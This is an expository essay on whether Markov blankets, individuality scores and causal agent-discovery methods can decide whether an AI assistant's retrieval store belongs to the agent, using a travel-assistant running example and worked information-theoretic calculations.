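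- **Using a coarser description.** The proportion of notes about trains may settle even though the number of notes keeps growing.
- **Using a shorter time scale.** Parr and colleagues allow the steady state itself to change slowly. A store of a million records hardly changes in an afternoon, so we could treat it as fixed for that long.

The first two change how the store works, while the others change only how the modeller describes it. Whether the theory applies to an append-only store therefore depends on the level of detail and time scale the modeller chooses.

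Ramstead largely accepts the criticisms of the steady-state formulation, but notes that it is only one version of the theory. He adds that the theory doesn't require a system to pass through all its possible states, only to have some measurable characteristics. The path-based version needs no steady state, so it can describe an append-only store without these adjustments. But it relies on the whole-history blanket, which holds wherever we put the store.

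## Do Markov blankets settle whether an external memory is part of a mind?

Philosophers have already applied Markov blankets to a memory much like the retrieval store, the notebook that Otto uses in Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment. Otto writes down whatever he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, as someone with a good memory would recall it. Clark and Chalmers concluded that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he opens the notebook, and that the entry is part of his mind.

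Their argument relies on the parity principle. Under this principle, something in the world is part of a thought process while it does a job that we would readily count as part of one if it happened inside someone's head. To avoid counting every library book as part of its reader's mind, Clark and Chalmers listed the features that distinguish the notebook. Otto nearly always has it with him and consults it, he can find entries easily, and he trusts them without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this was essential.

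The travel assistant's store meets the first two conditions, because a program searches it on every turn. The model probably also trusts what it receives, since the wrong documentation misled the coding agents that Zhang and colleagues tested. The last condition separates the two kinds of store, because the model wrote every record in a private store but had no part in the records that other people put in a shared one. So the conditions favour counting a private store as part of the assistant, but leave it unclear whether a shared store counts.

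To apply the parity principle, though, we need to know what counts as the head. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019), in *Multiscale integration*, note that people who argue this way take the individual as the default thinker and then ask what else to include. That starting point is fairly natural for a person, but for the assistant, someone first has to decide that the neural network counts as the head. Markov blankets seemed to offer a boundary that doesn't depend on such a decision.

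### Hohwy's boundary and Clark's replies

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy used Markov blankets to argue that the notebook is outside Otto's mind. As Facchin, in *Extended predictive minds*, and Clark report it, the argument has four premises:

- A mind is a system that keeps its free energy low. By continuing to exist, it provides evidence for its own model of the world, which Hohwy calls self-evidencing.
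- Such a system has a Markov blanket, and can only infer what lies beyond it.
- Many systems have blankets, some inside others. The one that matters is the one that is best, in the long run, at returning to a limited but not too small set of states.
- In a person, this is most plausibly the nervous system.

The mind then begins at the sense receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions about movement. Someone who shoots an attacking tiger uses a gun to reduce prediction error, but only briefly, so the gun is not part of the mind.

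Hohwy also had three objections to counting notebooks as part of the mind. First, it is unclear whether a notebook helps minimise prediction error. Second, a defender would have to show that the person and the notebook together minimise error about things outside them both. Third, the notebook would be both part of the mind and an object that the mind represents, which seems to give one organism two overlapping agents.

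Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, answers each objection. On the first, he argues that a part of an error-minimising system need not minimise errors itself. Some birds swallow stones that grind their food. The stones are inert, but they help keep the bird alive. Clark also imagines aliens whose brains store some memories as fixed images, which they must interpret afresh each time, much as Otto must read his notes. We would count those images as part of the aliens' minds, so being inert can't exclude the notebook.

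On the second objection, the address in the notebook is for a place outside both Otto and the notebook, so the larger system still has something external to predict. Clark compares the notebook to a spider's web, which is outside the spider's body but part of the system that keeps the spider alive.

In answer to the third, Clark considers a blind person's cane. While the person is using it, the cane marks the limit of the evidence that reaches the brain. If the person loses it, the cane becomes one more object in the world, and the brain has poorer evidence to work with. Clark concludes that we should identify an agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundary rather than with any fixed boundary. For example, a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly changes its body, food and way of moving but remains the same animal.

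Clark claims that living things have many blankets at once, that these can move, and that none is privileged in itself. Which one we emphasise depends on what we want to explain. This is enough to resist Hohwy's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the notebook is inside the mind. Clark doubts that blankets can decide such cases. In one experiment, people whose faces had been stiffened with Botox read emotional sentences more slowly. We can ask whether a facial expression is part of understanding the sentence or only an input to it, but Clark says that asking whether the expression is inside the mind's blanket brings us no closer to an answer.

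### Nested boundaries

The philosophers Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein accept most of Hohwy's premises, including the emphasis on the long run, but reach the opposite conclusion about Otto. In their view, boundaries are nested and can include things outside the body. An external resource is part of someone's mind if it is ready to play a part in the activity that keeps surprise low over time. Otto's notebook qualifies because he uses it regularly. They also require, more generally, that the resource belong to a system that produces and maintains its own existence through self-evidencing.

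Ramstead and colleagues go further and deny that there is a single correct boundary. They assume that anything that exists must be to some degree independent of its surroundings, and that a blanket expresses this independence. Cells have blankets, and so do organs, organisms, and organisms together with the surroundings they have shaped. The states on either side of a small blanket can belong to one larger system, so things that are separate at one scale can be integrated at another. In their view, all these boundaries are real, but which one is relevant depends on the phenomenon and the researcher's interests.

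No published source applies these four views to the running example, so the verdicts in the table are new.

| View | Private store | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Hohwy | Probably outside, since the model returns to the same state after each request and the store keeps changing | Outside, for the same reason |
| Clark | Inside when the assistant relies on it and we want to explain what the assistant remembers | Can be inside too, since nothing requires exclusive use |
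| Kirchhoff and Kiverstein | Inside if regular use keeps surprise low | Inside for every model that uses it regularly |
| Ramstead and colleagues | Inside some real boundaries and outside others | The same, with a further boundary around all the models that use it |

Whether the external memory counts as part of the mind is uncertain on Hohwy's account, because he wants a system to have both low prediction error and a limited set of states, and these can conflict. The note about Monday's train recommendation helps the system predict its user, reducing the average surprise of a message stating the user's plan from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. But the note could record either train with equal probability, which adds 1 bit of uncertainty about the system's own state. The model alone avoids this added uncertainty but predicts the user less well. Hohwy also excludes sets of states that are "too small",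 which may rule out a network that starts afresh with every request.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's general condition raises a different problem, because the assistant doesn't maintain its own existence. Engineers repair the servers and a company pays for the electricity. If we apply the condition strictly, neither the model nor the store is part of a mind. If we relax it to require only that the system keeps working, it no longer explains why self-evidencing matters.

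Shared stores also make Hohwy's worry about overlapping agents harder to answer. Clark's cane is inside the boundary at some times and outside it at others, but two models can rely on one store at the same time. If the store were part of both, a colleague's correction to it would change two agents at once. We might accept this, as we might for a couple who share a diary, but it doesn't fit the nested scheme of Ramstead and colleagues, which divides a system into separate parts at each scale and groups those parts into larger ones. At the scale of the individual models, the store must belong to one of them or count as a third part, and only the larger boundary contains both models and the store.

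In a close software parallel to Clark's caterpillar, a developer can replace an assistant's language model with a newer one and keep the store, so the assistant still knows which trains the user dislikes. We could say that one assistant persists through the change and the store is the part that lasted, or we could draw the boundary around the network alone and say that the old assistant is gone and a new one has inherited its notes. Both descriptions fit the facts, and the definition of a Markov blanket gives no reason to prefer either.

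### Boundaries in a graph and boundaries in the world

These arguments all assume that a blanket can be the real edge of a mind, which Bruineberg and colleagues question. They call a Markov blanket a Pearl blanket when it is a property of a model's graph that helps a researcher work out which variables to consult, and a Friston blanket when it is supposed to be a real boundary of a physical system. In their view, much of the literature treats Pearl blankets as if they were Friston blankets. They compare this to reading a map's contour lines, which are only a device of the mapmaker, as if they stood for rivers. For example, a paper by Micah Allen and Friston states that a system's existence "depends upon conserving its boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket".

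Bruineberg and colleagues connect each kind of blanket with a different research project. In "inference with a model", an organism uses a model of its surroundings to work out what it can't observe, and a blanket may simplify the calculation. In "inference within a model", a scientist represents the organism and its surroundings as one network and uses it to identify the organism's boundary.

Either project could study the assistant. In the first, the assistant may infer from a message that the user wants a direct train, and we might use a blanket in its model of travellers to identify the relevant clues. That blanket doesn't show where the assistant ends. The graph of the running example belongs to the second project, because it contains the user, the model and the store. To treat one of its blankets as the assistant's real boundary, we need the further premise that this graph has the right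 variables. Reading the code doesn't establish that premise, because the same code fits graphs with and without the retrieved passage, and these graphs give the activations different blankets.

Bruineberg and colleagues also give an example in which a reasonable graph gives the wrong boundary. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If we take the brain's command as the interior, the neurons are its child and the hammer is their other parent. The hammer is therefore part of the blanket, although it is not part of the patient's boundary with the world.

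A shared store produces the same result. Suppose the activations H and the output A are inside. The output and other people's edits E both change the store, so the edits are a co-parent and the blanket is {I, R, S, M, E}. A colleague who never uses the assistant but corrects a timetable overnight becomes part of the model's boundary by writing to the same file. With a private store, there is no E, and the blanket is {I, R, S, M}.

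### Replies to the distinction

In commentaries on Bruineberg and colleagues' article, Ramstead, Parr and Friston all defend the free-energy literature by arguing that there is only one kind of blanket, a statement about conditional independence that researchers use in different settings. Bruineberg and colleagues answer that a Friston blanket also restricts which variables may affect which, and that these restrictions don't follow from Pearl's definition. They add that Friston, in his own commentary, says both that the two blankets are the same and that the free-energy principle uses blankets ontologically, to say what exists.

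The disagreement matters little for the store, because all three placements of the store qualify with or without the restrictions, unless we apply the steady-state test. That test would also exclude ordinary memory.

In *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, Kiefer and Hohwy defend drawing conclusions about the world from a graph. They hold that a theory represents reality by having a similar structure, so when a model predicts well, we have reason to think the world is arranged as the model describes. They turn the comparison with maps to their own use. A hiker who sees contour lines close together rightly expects a steep climb without thinking the hillside has lines on it, and we can likewise learn about an organism from a graph without thinking it is made of labelled circles. To the complaint that blankets depend on a scientist's choices, they reply that the world contains many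 sets of dependencies, some more interesting than others, and that choosing one to study doesn't make it unreal.

This is a good answer to the charge of confusing maps with territory. The independences in the running example are real in this sense, since an engineer could check them by running the program many times. But the answer doesn't help us choose among the three boundaries around the model and its store, because all three are then real. Kiefer and Hohwy seem to accept this, writing that the free-energy principle is interesting for its account of how systems maintain their boundaries, and not as a tool for telling organisms from their environments, "which we can do well enough without it". That is usually true for organisms, but people disagree about where the boundary of an assistant with a store lies.

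Anil Seth, Tomasz Korbak and Alexander Tschantz suggest a continuum instead of a sharp division. Literalism, the view that the world itself consists of such networks, is at one end, and instrumentalism, which treats blankets only as useful tools, is at the other. Various kinds of realism lie in between. Bruineberg and colleagues welcome the continuum but object to placing Pearl blankets at one end and Friston blankets at the other, since someone could use a Friston blanket purely as a tool, or a Pearl blanket to find real features of the world. Moving along the continuum changes whether we take the boundaries to be real or only useful, but there are still three to choose from.

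Some defenders invoke the free-energy principle and count only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that this still includes too much. Researchers have described the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, as minimising free energy, and have applied the same framework to enzyme reactions and the Earth's climate. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) goes further and uses blankets to identify physical objects in general, whether or not they are alive or have goals. Even if there were only one blanket around the model and its store, it would give us reason to treat them as one object, but not as one agent.

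### Is the reasoning circular?

Marco Facchin differs from Bruineberg and colleagues in granting, for the sake of argument, that blankets are real boundaries. Facchin then gives three arguments that blankets still can't settle whether minds extend beyond the organism. Facchin believes minds do extend, so the arguments are not a defence of Hohwy.

The first objection is that the reasoning is circular. If a blanket is by definition the boundary of an organism, then using it as the boundary of the mind assumes that the mind stops where the organism does. If blankets are instead multiple and nested, we need a criterion for choosing one, and that criterion, not the blanket, determines where the mind stops. In either case, we have to choose which variables we are interested in before we can find their blanket. Facchin points out that Friston did this in a well-known 2013 simulation, in which moving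 particles form a cell-like cluster. Friston first picked the eight most strongly connected particles as the interior, then worked out their blanket.

This objection clearly succeeds against using the definition alone to decide whether the store is part of the mind, because in the running example the store was inside the boundary exactly when we had put it there. Facchin acknowledges newer methods that try to identify blankets directly from the connections between parts of the brain, but notes that these also find many nested blankets.

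The argument is less decisive against people who openly choose a boundary according to their interests. Facchin replies that whether a mind extends is a fact independent of anyone's interests. A scientist who studies only the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, doesn't thereby show that the mind is the hippocampus. This reply is persuasive when applied to people, since most of us think there is a fact about where Otto's mind is. It is less clearly persuasive when applied to the assistant, because an engineer who draws the boundary in one place for a security review and in another for a memory test may not believe there is any further fact to find. Facchin's argument then shows that the engineer chose the boundary to suit a purpose, which the engineer would readily admit.

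### Does the long-run criterion treat inside and outside alike?

Hohwy, like Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, holds that a mind consists of whatever minimises free energy on average and in the long run. He disagrees with them about the notebook, which suggests that this criterion is hard to apply. Facchin's second argument is that it also gives wrong answers.

This criterion includes too much. Clothes help keep our body temperature near 36.6 °C, and we wear them for most of our lives, but they aren't part of our minds. Neither is the liver, which also helps regulate temperature and which most people keep for life, so excluding clothes because we change them wouldn't solve the problem. Facchin's explanation is that parts of a mind should at least do something with information.

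It also leaves out too much. Suppose surgeons remove part of a child's brain after an injury, and the child recovers and lives a long life. The removed part contributed nothing for most of that life, but it was surely part of the child's mind before the operation. The same goes for the many neural connections that the brain prunes as it develops. If we don't require parts of the brain to contribute over the long run, then under the parity principle, we can't require it of a notebook.

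Both halves of the argument also apply to the assistant. A data centre's cooling system keeps the processors at a working temperature for years, so the long-run criterion would count both the cooling system and the store as part of the assistant. Facchin's requirement about information would exclude the cooling system, but it wouldn't settle whether the store is part of the assistant, because the store holds information wherever we draw the boundary.

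The other half is stronger, because the model's activations typically last only as long as a single request. Anyone who excludes the note about Leeds because the system will delete it next week should also exclude the activations, which will be gone in seconds. Almost nothing that the model does would then be part of the assistant. A defender could reply that activations as a type are always present when the model runs, but records as a type are always present too, so this reply would include the store too. The long-run criterion therefore can't justify excluding a store on the grounds that its contents change.

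### Is everything inside by definition?

Facchin's third argument combines two claims from the literature, that the mind is whatever lies within a certain blanket and that "internal" means lying within that blanket. Together they make every part of the mind internal by definition, even Otto's notebook if it is part of his mind. Hohwy noticed that on this definition Clark counts as an internalist, someone who thinks the mind is entirely internal. Facchin takes this as a reason to reject the definition, since Clark is among the best-known opponents of internalism. The two sides disagree about the world, so redefining "internal" can't settle their dispute. Some "internalists" would still think the mind is only the brain, and others that it includes notebooks.

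The argument works as a warning that the word "internal" can mislead. If we put the query, the store, the passage and the activations within one blanket, the store becomes "internal" in the sense used by the free-energy principle. It may still be on a separate computer, where colleagues can edit it and an engineer can disconnect it from the model. Someone who has been told that the assistant's memory is internal could easily assume that it is on the same computer as the model and that nobody can edit or disconnect it.

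But the argument is less of a problem here than in the debate about minds. That debate is about whether anything outside the organism is part of the mind, so a definition that makes everything internal leaves nothing to debate. Our question is whether the store belongs to the agent, and we can ask it without using the word "internal". We still have to choose between a blanket with the store inside and one with the store outside, and the circularity argument is a more serious problem for that choice.

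## Can the boundary be found from data instead of being chosen?

The circularity objection applies because someone has to pick the interior before looking for its blanket. The objection would be much weaker if an algorithm could find both from a record of the system's behavior. One approach is to fit a movable boundary to the data. Another is to score groups of variables by how well their past predicts their future.

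### Fitting a boundary that can move

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead accept that blankets are too common to pick out objects on their own. They therefore look, among all the divisions that have a blanket, for the one that gives the simplest accurate description of the whole system.

Their algorithm starts from measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a burning fuse. It assumes that three hidden summaries produce these measurements: z for the inside of an object, b for its boundary and s for the environment. Each summary is a short list of numbers that change over time. Every element also has a hidden label at each moment, which determines which summary its measurements reflect:

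yᵢ(t) = C · x(t) + D + noise, where x is z, b or s, depending on the label of element i at time t

Two restrictions make this a search for blankets. The summaries z and s can affect each other only through b, and an element can't change from internal to external without first being part of the boundary. Because the labels can change, an object such as a flame can persist while material passes through it.

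The algorithm finds the labels by repeating three steps. It works out the most plausible labels given its current estimate of the summaries, re-estimates the summaries given those labels, and then adjusts the parameters, such as how strongly b affects z. Different runs can end with different labels, so Beck and Ramstead ran each test at least ten times and kept the run with the best score on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises unnecessary complexity.

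One test, on a simulated Newton's cradle (a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum to each other), produced different boundaries for the same motion. In the most common solution, the moving balls are the object, whichever side they are on, and the resting balls are the environment. In the next most common one, the resting balls are the boundary, the ball swinging on one side is the object, and the ball on the other side is the environment. Beck and Ramstead point out that people see the cradle in both ways.

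The fuse data came from 200 simulated flames, each measured at 200 points. The best fits labelled the flame as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as the environment. Surprisingly, the environment's summary tracked the flame's position best, while the internal summary mainly tracked the heat released. Some runs instead labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but scored worse.

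The term "object" applies only loosely in the other two tests. In the Lorenz system, a single point moves chaotically between two regions, and the algorithm labelled it as object in one region and environment in the other. In a simulated cell, the algorithm gave the membrane a new object label after the membrane grew rotating arms. An assistant might likewise get a new label if its store grew from ten notes to ten thousand.

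### What the user still supplies

The algorithm removes the need to draw the boundary by hand, but the user still chooses:

- what to measure, and how often
- how many objects to allow for
- how many numbers each summary contains
- in how many different ways elements with the same label can behave
- the form of the equations, which are linear in these tests
- the measure for comparing runs.

Making the boundary a matter of degree still requires such choices. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the sharp boundary with a continuous measure of how well each point in space separates inside from outside, but defines that measure relative to an observer and a scale of observation.

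The equations also treat z and s alike, so the algorithm, like Pearl's definition, can't identify which side is the agent. This matters less for the store, because the dispute there is mainly about grouping. If the records were on the same side of the boundary as the activations, with the user on the other side, that would support counting the store as part of the assistant.

This method would work poorly on a read-only store because the records never change, and any of the three labels can reproduce a constant measurement about equally well. A store that the model writes to would give the algorithm more variation to use. A record might be part of the boundary on turns when the search returns it and external on the others, much as the blind person's cane in Clark's example becomes external when the person drops it.

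### Agents that move and stores that get copied

Movable labels are also relevant to an objection to using blankets for agents at all. *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that uses a causal graph with a variable for what is at each place at each time. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If a robot always drives straight ahead, we can list the places it will occupy and draw a blanket around them.

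But suppose the robot turns left at a red light and right at a green one. If we put both routes inside the blanket, we include an empty street, and if we include only one, we lose the robot whenever it takes the other. We can't wait to see which way it turns, because whether a set is a blanket depends on the probabilities of all possible runs, not on the outcome of one. We could give the robot its own variables, which follow it wherever it goes, but we would have to know what the robot is before we could build that graph.

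In the comments, John Wentworth replied that this rules out only blankets made of the graph's own variables. A blanket can also be a quantity calculated from many variables, such as the temperature of the robot's casing, wherever the casing is. Demski accepted this and marked the post as no longer endorsed, but added that such quantities may have no causal graph, which makes it hard to say what the agent's inputs and outputs are. Another commenter proposed deriving a simpler causal graph from the detailed one, so that interventions on the two graphs match.

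Wentworth thought part of the argument still holds, because anyone who knows which quantities form the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because we can know that the casing's temperature belongs to the blanket without knowing where the casing is.

The store M in the running example is a quantity of this kind, because it stands for whatever file the search program reads, on whatever server. If the operator moves the file whenever traffic is heavy, a graph with a variable for each server has Eisenstat's problem, but the graph with M doesn't. Demski is right that we don't need to know which server holds the file. But Wentworth's point also has some merit. We identified M by its connection to this assistant's search program, so we had already singled out the assistant.

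If an engineer copies the store and starts a second assistant on the copy, there are now two Ms, and the definition also doesn't determine which of them continues the original. If two assistants share a store, the same file meets the definition of M for both, since each assistant's search program reads it.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, offers a way to count copies in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Comparing the contents of exact copies can't tell them apart, so Doubrovinski changes one and checks whether the change reaches the other. In the ship of Theseus puzzle, workers replace a ship's planks one by one and build a second ship from the old planks. A change made to the ship before the work starts carries through to both later ships. After the work, a change to one doesn't reach the other, so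 one individual has split into two. Doubrovinski holds that there is no further fact about which is the original.

No published source applies this test to a retrieval store, but the extension is simple. If a store is copied, edits made before the copying appear in both stores and later edits appear in only one, so the test counts two stores. If software keeps the copies synchronised, edits pass between them and the test doesn't count them as separate. The test shows how many stores there are, but not whether any of them is part of an agent. The modeller must also specify beforehand which parts can be changed independently.

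### Scoring a group by how well it predicts itself

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, define an individual as a group of variables that carries information from its past into its future. An individual needs no membrane and needn't reproduce, so an ant colony could qualify. We divide all the variables into a candidate C and its surroundings W, and calculate three quantities from one time step to the next. Here I(X ; Y) is the mutual information, the measure used earlier for what the note and the user's plan share:

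A* = I(Cₙ₊₁ ; Cₙ)

A = I(Cₙ₊₁ ; Cₙ | Wₙ)

nC = I(Cₙ₊₁ ; Wₙ | Cₙ)

A* measures how well the candidate's present state predicts its next one. A measures how much the candidate's present state adds to that prediction when we already know its surroundings. nC measures how much the surroundings add when we already know the candidate's present state. A high nC suggests that outside events control the candidate.

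The following application to the running example is new. Let each arrow in the graph take one time step, so the activations at step n + 1 depend on the input and the retrieved passage at step n. If the candidate consists only of the model's activations, the input and the passage are part of its surroundings. Once we know both, the earlier activations don't help predict the next ones, so A is exactly zero. If we add the store to the candidate, A is above zero whenever the store's contents help predict its later contents and those later contents can't already be known from the surroundings.

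We can calculate the score for the earlier case in which a note and the user's travel plan share 0.531 bits. Neither the note nor the plan changes during Tuesday's conversation about restaurants. If we count only information about trains, the note perfectly predicts its own later state, so A* is 1 bit. The user's plan, part of the surroundings, already provides 0.531 bits of that, so A is 0.469 bits.

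The present-time blanket gave the opposite result: it failed once the store was inside, because the store and the world share information. Krakauer and colleagues count the same 0.531 bits, which here equal A* − A, as information the individual has about its environment, and they expect a well-adapted organism to have a lot of it. This treats memory more sensibly, since remembering something about the world no longer disqualifies a system from having a boundary.

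However, the score doesn't show that the model and its store belong together. The table gives the results for the restaurant conversation, again counting only information about trains.

| Candidate | A (bits) | A per variable | A* (bits) | A* per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, the activations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M, the store | 0.469 | 0.469 | 1 | 1 |
| H and M | 0.469 | 0.234 | 1 | 0.5 |
| M and S, the store and the user's plan | 1.469 | 0.734 | 1.469 | 0.734 |

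The store alone scores as high as the store and model together. This makes sense, because the current contents of a disk in a drawer also predict its future contents very well. A high score is evidence that something persists, but not that it acts.

### Where to stop adding variables

In an earlier version of the theory, a preprint with the same title, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) used the score to locate a boundary. They proposed enlarging the candidate until further additions no longer improve how well it predicts its own future. In the example, adding the activations to the store brings no improvement, while adding the user's plan raises A from 0.469 to 1.469 bits, so the procedure would add the user before the model.

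The 2020 paper acknowledges that A and A* never decrease as the candidate grows, so these measures can't determine a precise boundary without a penalty for size. It leaves the choice of penalty to future work.

In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) adjusted the scores for group size. They simulated ecosystems of mutating species and measured how well a group's populations predicted its later populations. Groups of five or six species scored highest at mutation rates up to 0.03, while single species scored highest at 0.042 and 0.045. So the group size with the best adjusted score can differ between systems, which is what we would want from a method for discovering individuals.

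If we divide the scores in the table by the number of variables, the store and the user's plan together score best on A, while the store alone and the plan alone tie for best on A*. The model with its store is not the best on either score. One note and an unrelated conversation are weak evidence about real assistants, but they show that the result depends on the choice of score and size penalty.

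The score also depends on the choice of variables and time step. Adding the model's output to the candidate can raise the model's score above zero, simply because the activations at one step affect the output at the next. As with the present-time blanket, the result for a read-only store depends on whether we treat its contents as a constant, which scores zero, or as a variable, which can score above zero. If the system deletes every note within a year, a one-year time step may reduce a writable store's score to zero. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the regularities they measure may disappear over very short or very long time steps.

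### An experiment on a real assistant

No published study appears to run either method on a language model with a retrieval store. The closest is *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Like both methods, it uses information theory, but it measures influence across a boundary the researchers have already chosen.

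A suitable experiment would run several hundred copies of the travel assistant with simulated users, so that the users' plans are on record. The copies would start with different notes, and there would be separate runs with read-only, private and shared stores. At each step, the researchers would log:

- the message, query, retrieved passage and output
- a compressed version of the activations, which are too numerous to analyse in full
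- the contents of every record, with its author and the time of each change
- the simulated user's plans
- every route by which stored text reached the prompt.

The last item is necessary because a log of search queries would miss both the memory that enters the prompt at the start and the files that enter only when the agent opens them. Zhang and colleagues describe both routes.

The main candidates to compare are the activations alone, the store alone, the model with its search program, the model with its search program and store, and the store with the user. With eight variables, the researchers could score all 254 divisions. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* notes that n variables have 2ⁿ − 2 divisions. Treating each of a thousand records as a separate variable would therefore give more than 10³⁰³ divisions, too many to score, so the researchers would need a search method such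 as blanket detection.

Researchers should fix the size penalty before seeing any results. They should also repeat the analysis without the retrieved passage, with the assembled prompt added, and with time steps of one word, one turn and one day. The table shows which outcomes would support each answer about the store.

| Answer | Blanket detection | Individuality score |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Records and activations share a label, and the user has the opposite one | The model with its search program and store beats its own parts and every group that includes the user |
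| Outside the agent | Records share a label with the user, and the activations have the opposite one | A group without the store, or one that joins it to the user, beats every group that joins it to the model |
| Part of the boundary | Records have the boundary label, at least on turns when the search returns them | No direct test, since the score has no separate category for a boundary |
| No fact of the matter | Equally good fits disagree, or the labels change with the description | The best group changes with the size cost or time step |

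The small example suggests the individuality score would give the last result. Blanket detection is harder to predict because the model and a private store affect each other on almost every turn, and a simple description might group them together.

Even if both methods put the store on the model's side, they would not show that the combined unit is an agent. Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help predict data and describe it compactly.

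## How does causal discovery of agents work?

The methods in the previous section can pick out a flame or a disk in a drawer, neither of which pursues a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead starts by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects on the world.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, even though it stops the water as well as one chosen for the job, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

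Observing what the firm and the rock actually do isn't enough to tell them apart, because they differ in what they would do in other circumstances. Kenton and colleagues make this objection to an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and others, which counts a system as an agent if assuming it has a goal lets us describe its behaviour more briefly. The rock could pass that test by accident, and a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice could fail it because its behaviour is already too simple to describe more briefly. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the causal definition under the name "functional agency", because the definition concerns how a system functions and not whether it has experiences.

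### A second variable for each mechanism

Testing the definition means changing how actions affect the world and checking whether the policy changes too. A mechanised causal graph can represent the result because it includes a variable for the policy, which an ordinary causal graph lacks.

*Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) uses the example of Mr Jones, who turns on a sprinkler to make the grass greener. Whether the sprinkler is on and how green the grass is are ordinary, or object-level, variables. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its direct causes. The sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's mechanism is how the grass responds to water. If someone replaced the lawn with a type of grass that needs less water, Mr Jones might water it less. The causal graph therefore has an arrow from the grass's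 mechanism to the watering policy, although the object-level arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass.

Each object-level variable V has exactly one mechanism, which Kenton and colleagues write as Ṽ. Object-level arrows can't form a loop, but arrows between mechanisms can, because two agents may each adapt to the other's policy. Such a loop can have one solution, several or none. Kenton and colleagues assume there is exactly one, while *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) uses the whole set of solutions, each of which gives its own probability distribution.

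Much research on causality assumes that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For instance, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in every country, however high the land is. Agents can be detected because they violate this assumption.

An agent can adapt to an intervention on a mechanism but not to one on an object-level variable. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) distinguishes the two by timing. A mechanism intervention happens before the agents choose their policies, and an object-level intervention happens after. For example, Mr Jones can plan a different routine if we tell him about the new grass in spring, but if we paint the lawn green one afternoon, his routine for that day is already set.

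Repeated trials make this distinction easier to apply. To intervene on a mechanism, an experimenter changes the conditions in every trial so the system can learn about the change. The experimenter then measures the policy by observing many trials after learning has settled. To intervene on an object-level variable, the experimenter changes it in just one of these later trials.

### Finding the arrows

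Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse's final position (X) is the chosen side with probability p = 0.75 and the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The object-level graph is D → X → U. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy D̃, the iciness X̃, which sets p, and the cheese distribution Ũ, which sets q.

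If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the probability is 0.30. In general, the advantage of going right is:

(probability if right) − (probability if left) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

With the original values, this is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the best policy is to go right.

Algorithm 1 starts by finding the arrows. For each ordered pair of variables, we hold all the others fixed, vary the first and check whether the second changes. If it changes under any setting of the remaining variables, we draw an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse example has six variables, counting mechanisms, and so thirty ordered pairs. The table shows five of these pairs.

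| What we vary | What we hold fixed | What happens | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, from left to right | p = 0.75 | The chance of ending up on the right rises from 0.25 to 0.75 | D → X |
| D, from left to right | The mouse's position X | The chance of getting the cheese stays the same | No arrow from D to U |
| q, from 0.9 to 0.1 | p = 0.75 | The policy changes from right to left | Ũ → D̃ |
| p, from 0.75 to 0.25 | q = 0.9 | The policy changes from right to left | X̃ → D̃ |
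| The policy, from right to left | q = 0.9 | The floor is as icy as before | No arrow from D̃ to X̃ |

The change must be large enough to alter the policy. If we reduce p only to 0.6, the advantage of going right falls from 0.40 to 0.16, but right is still the better choice, so the policy stays the same and we miss the arrow from X̃ to D̃.

In a comment on the forum post *Discovering Agents* by zac_kenton (2022), Kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs of variables does. But to rule out an arrow, the algorithm as written has to try every setting of the other variables, and each additional two-valued variable doubles the number of settings. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods, though these usually need further assumptions.

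### Finding the goal

The mouse's policy responds to both the iciness and the cheese distribution, but the mouse's position matters only as a way of getting the cheese. To separate goals from means, Algorithm 1 uses structural mechanism interventions. These set a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes:

P(V | direct causes of V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = P(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ))

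We can use them to cut a variable off from its children, by making each child ignore it. Because they are mechanism interventions, the agent can learn about them and adapt. An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when we cut W off from its children. This suggests that W matters for its own sake.
- Ṽ no longer responds to W̃ when we cut V off from its children. This suggests that V adapts because of its effects.

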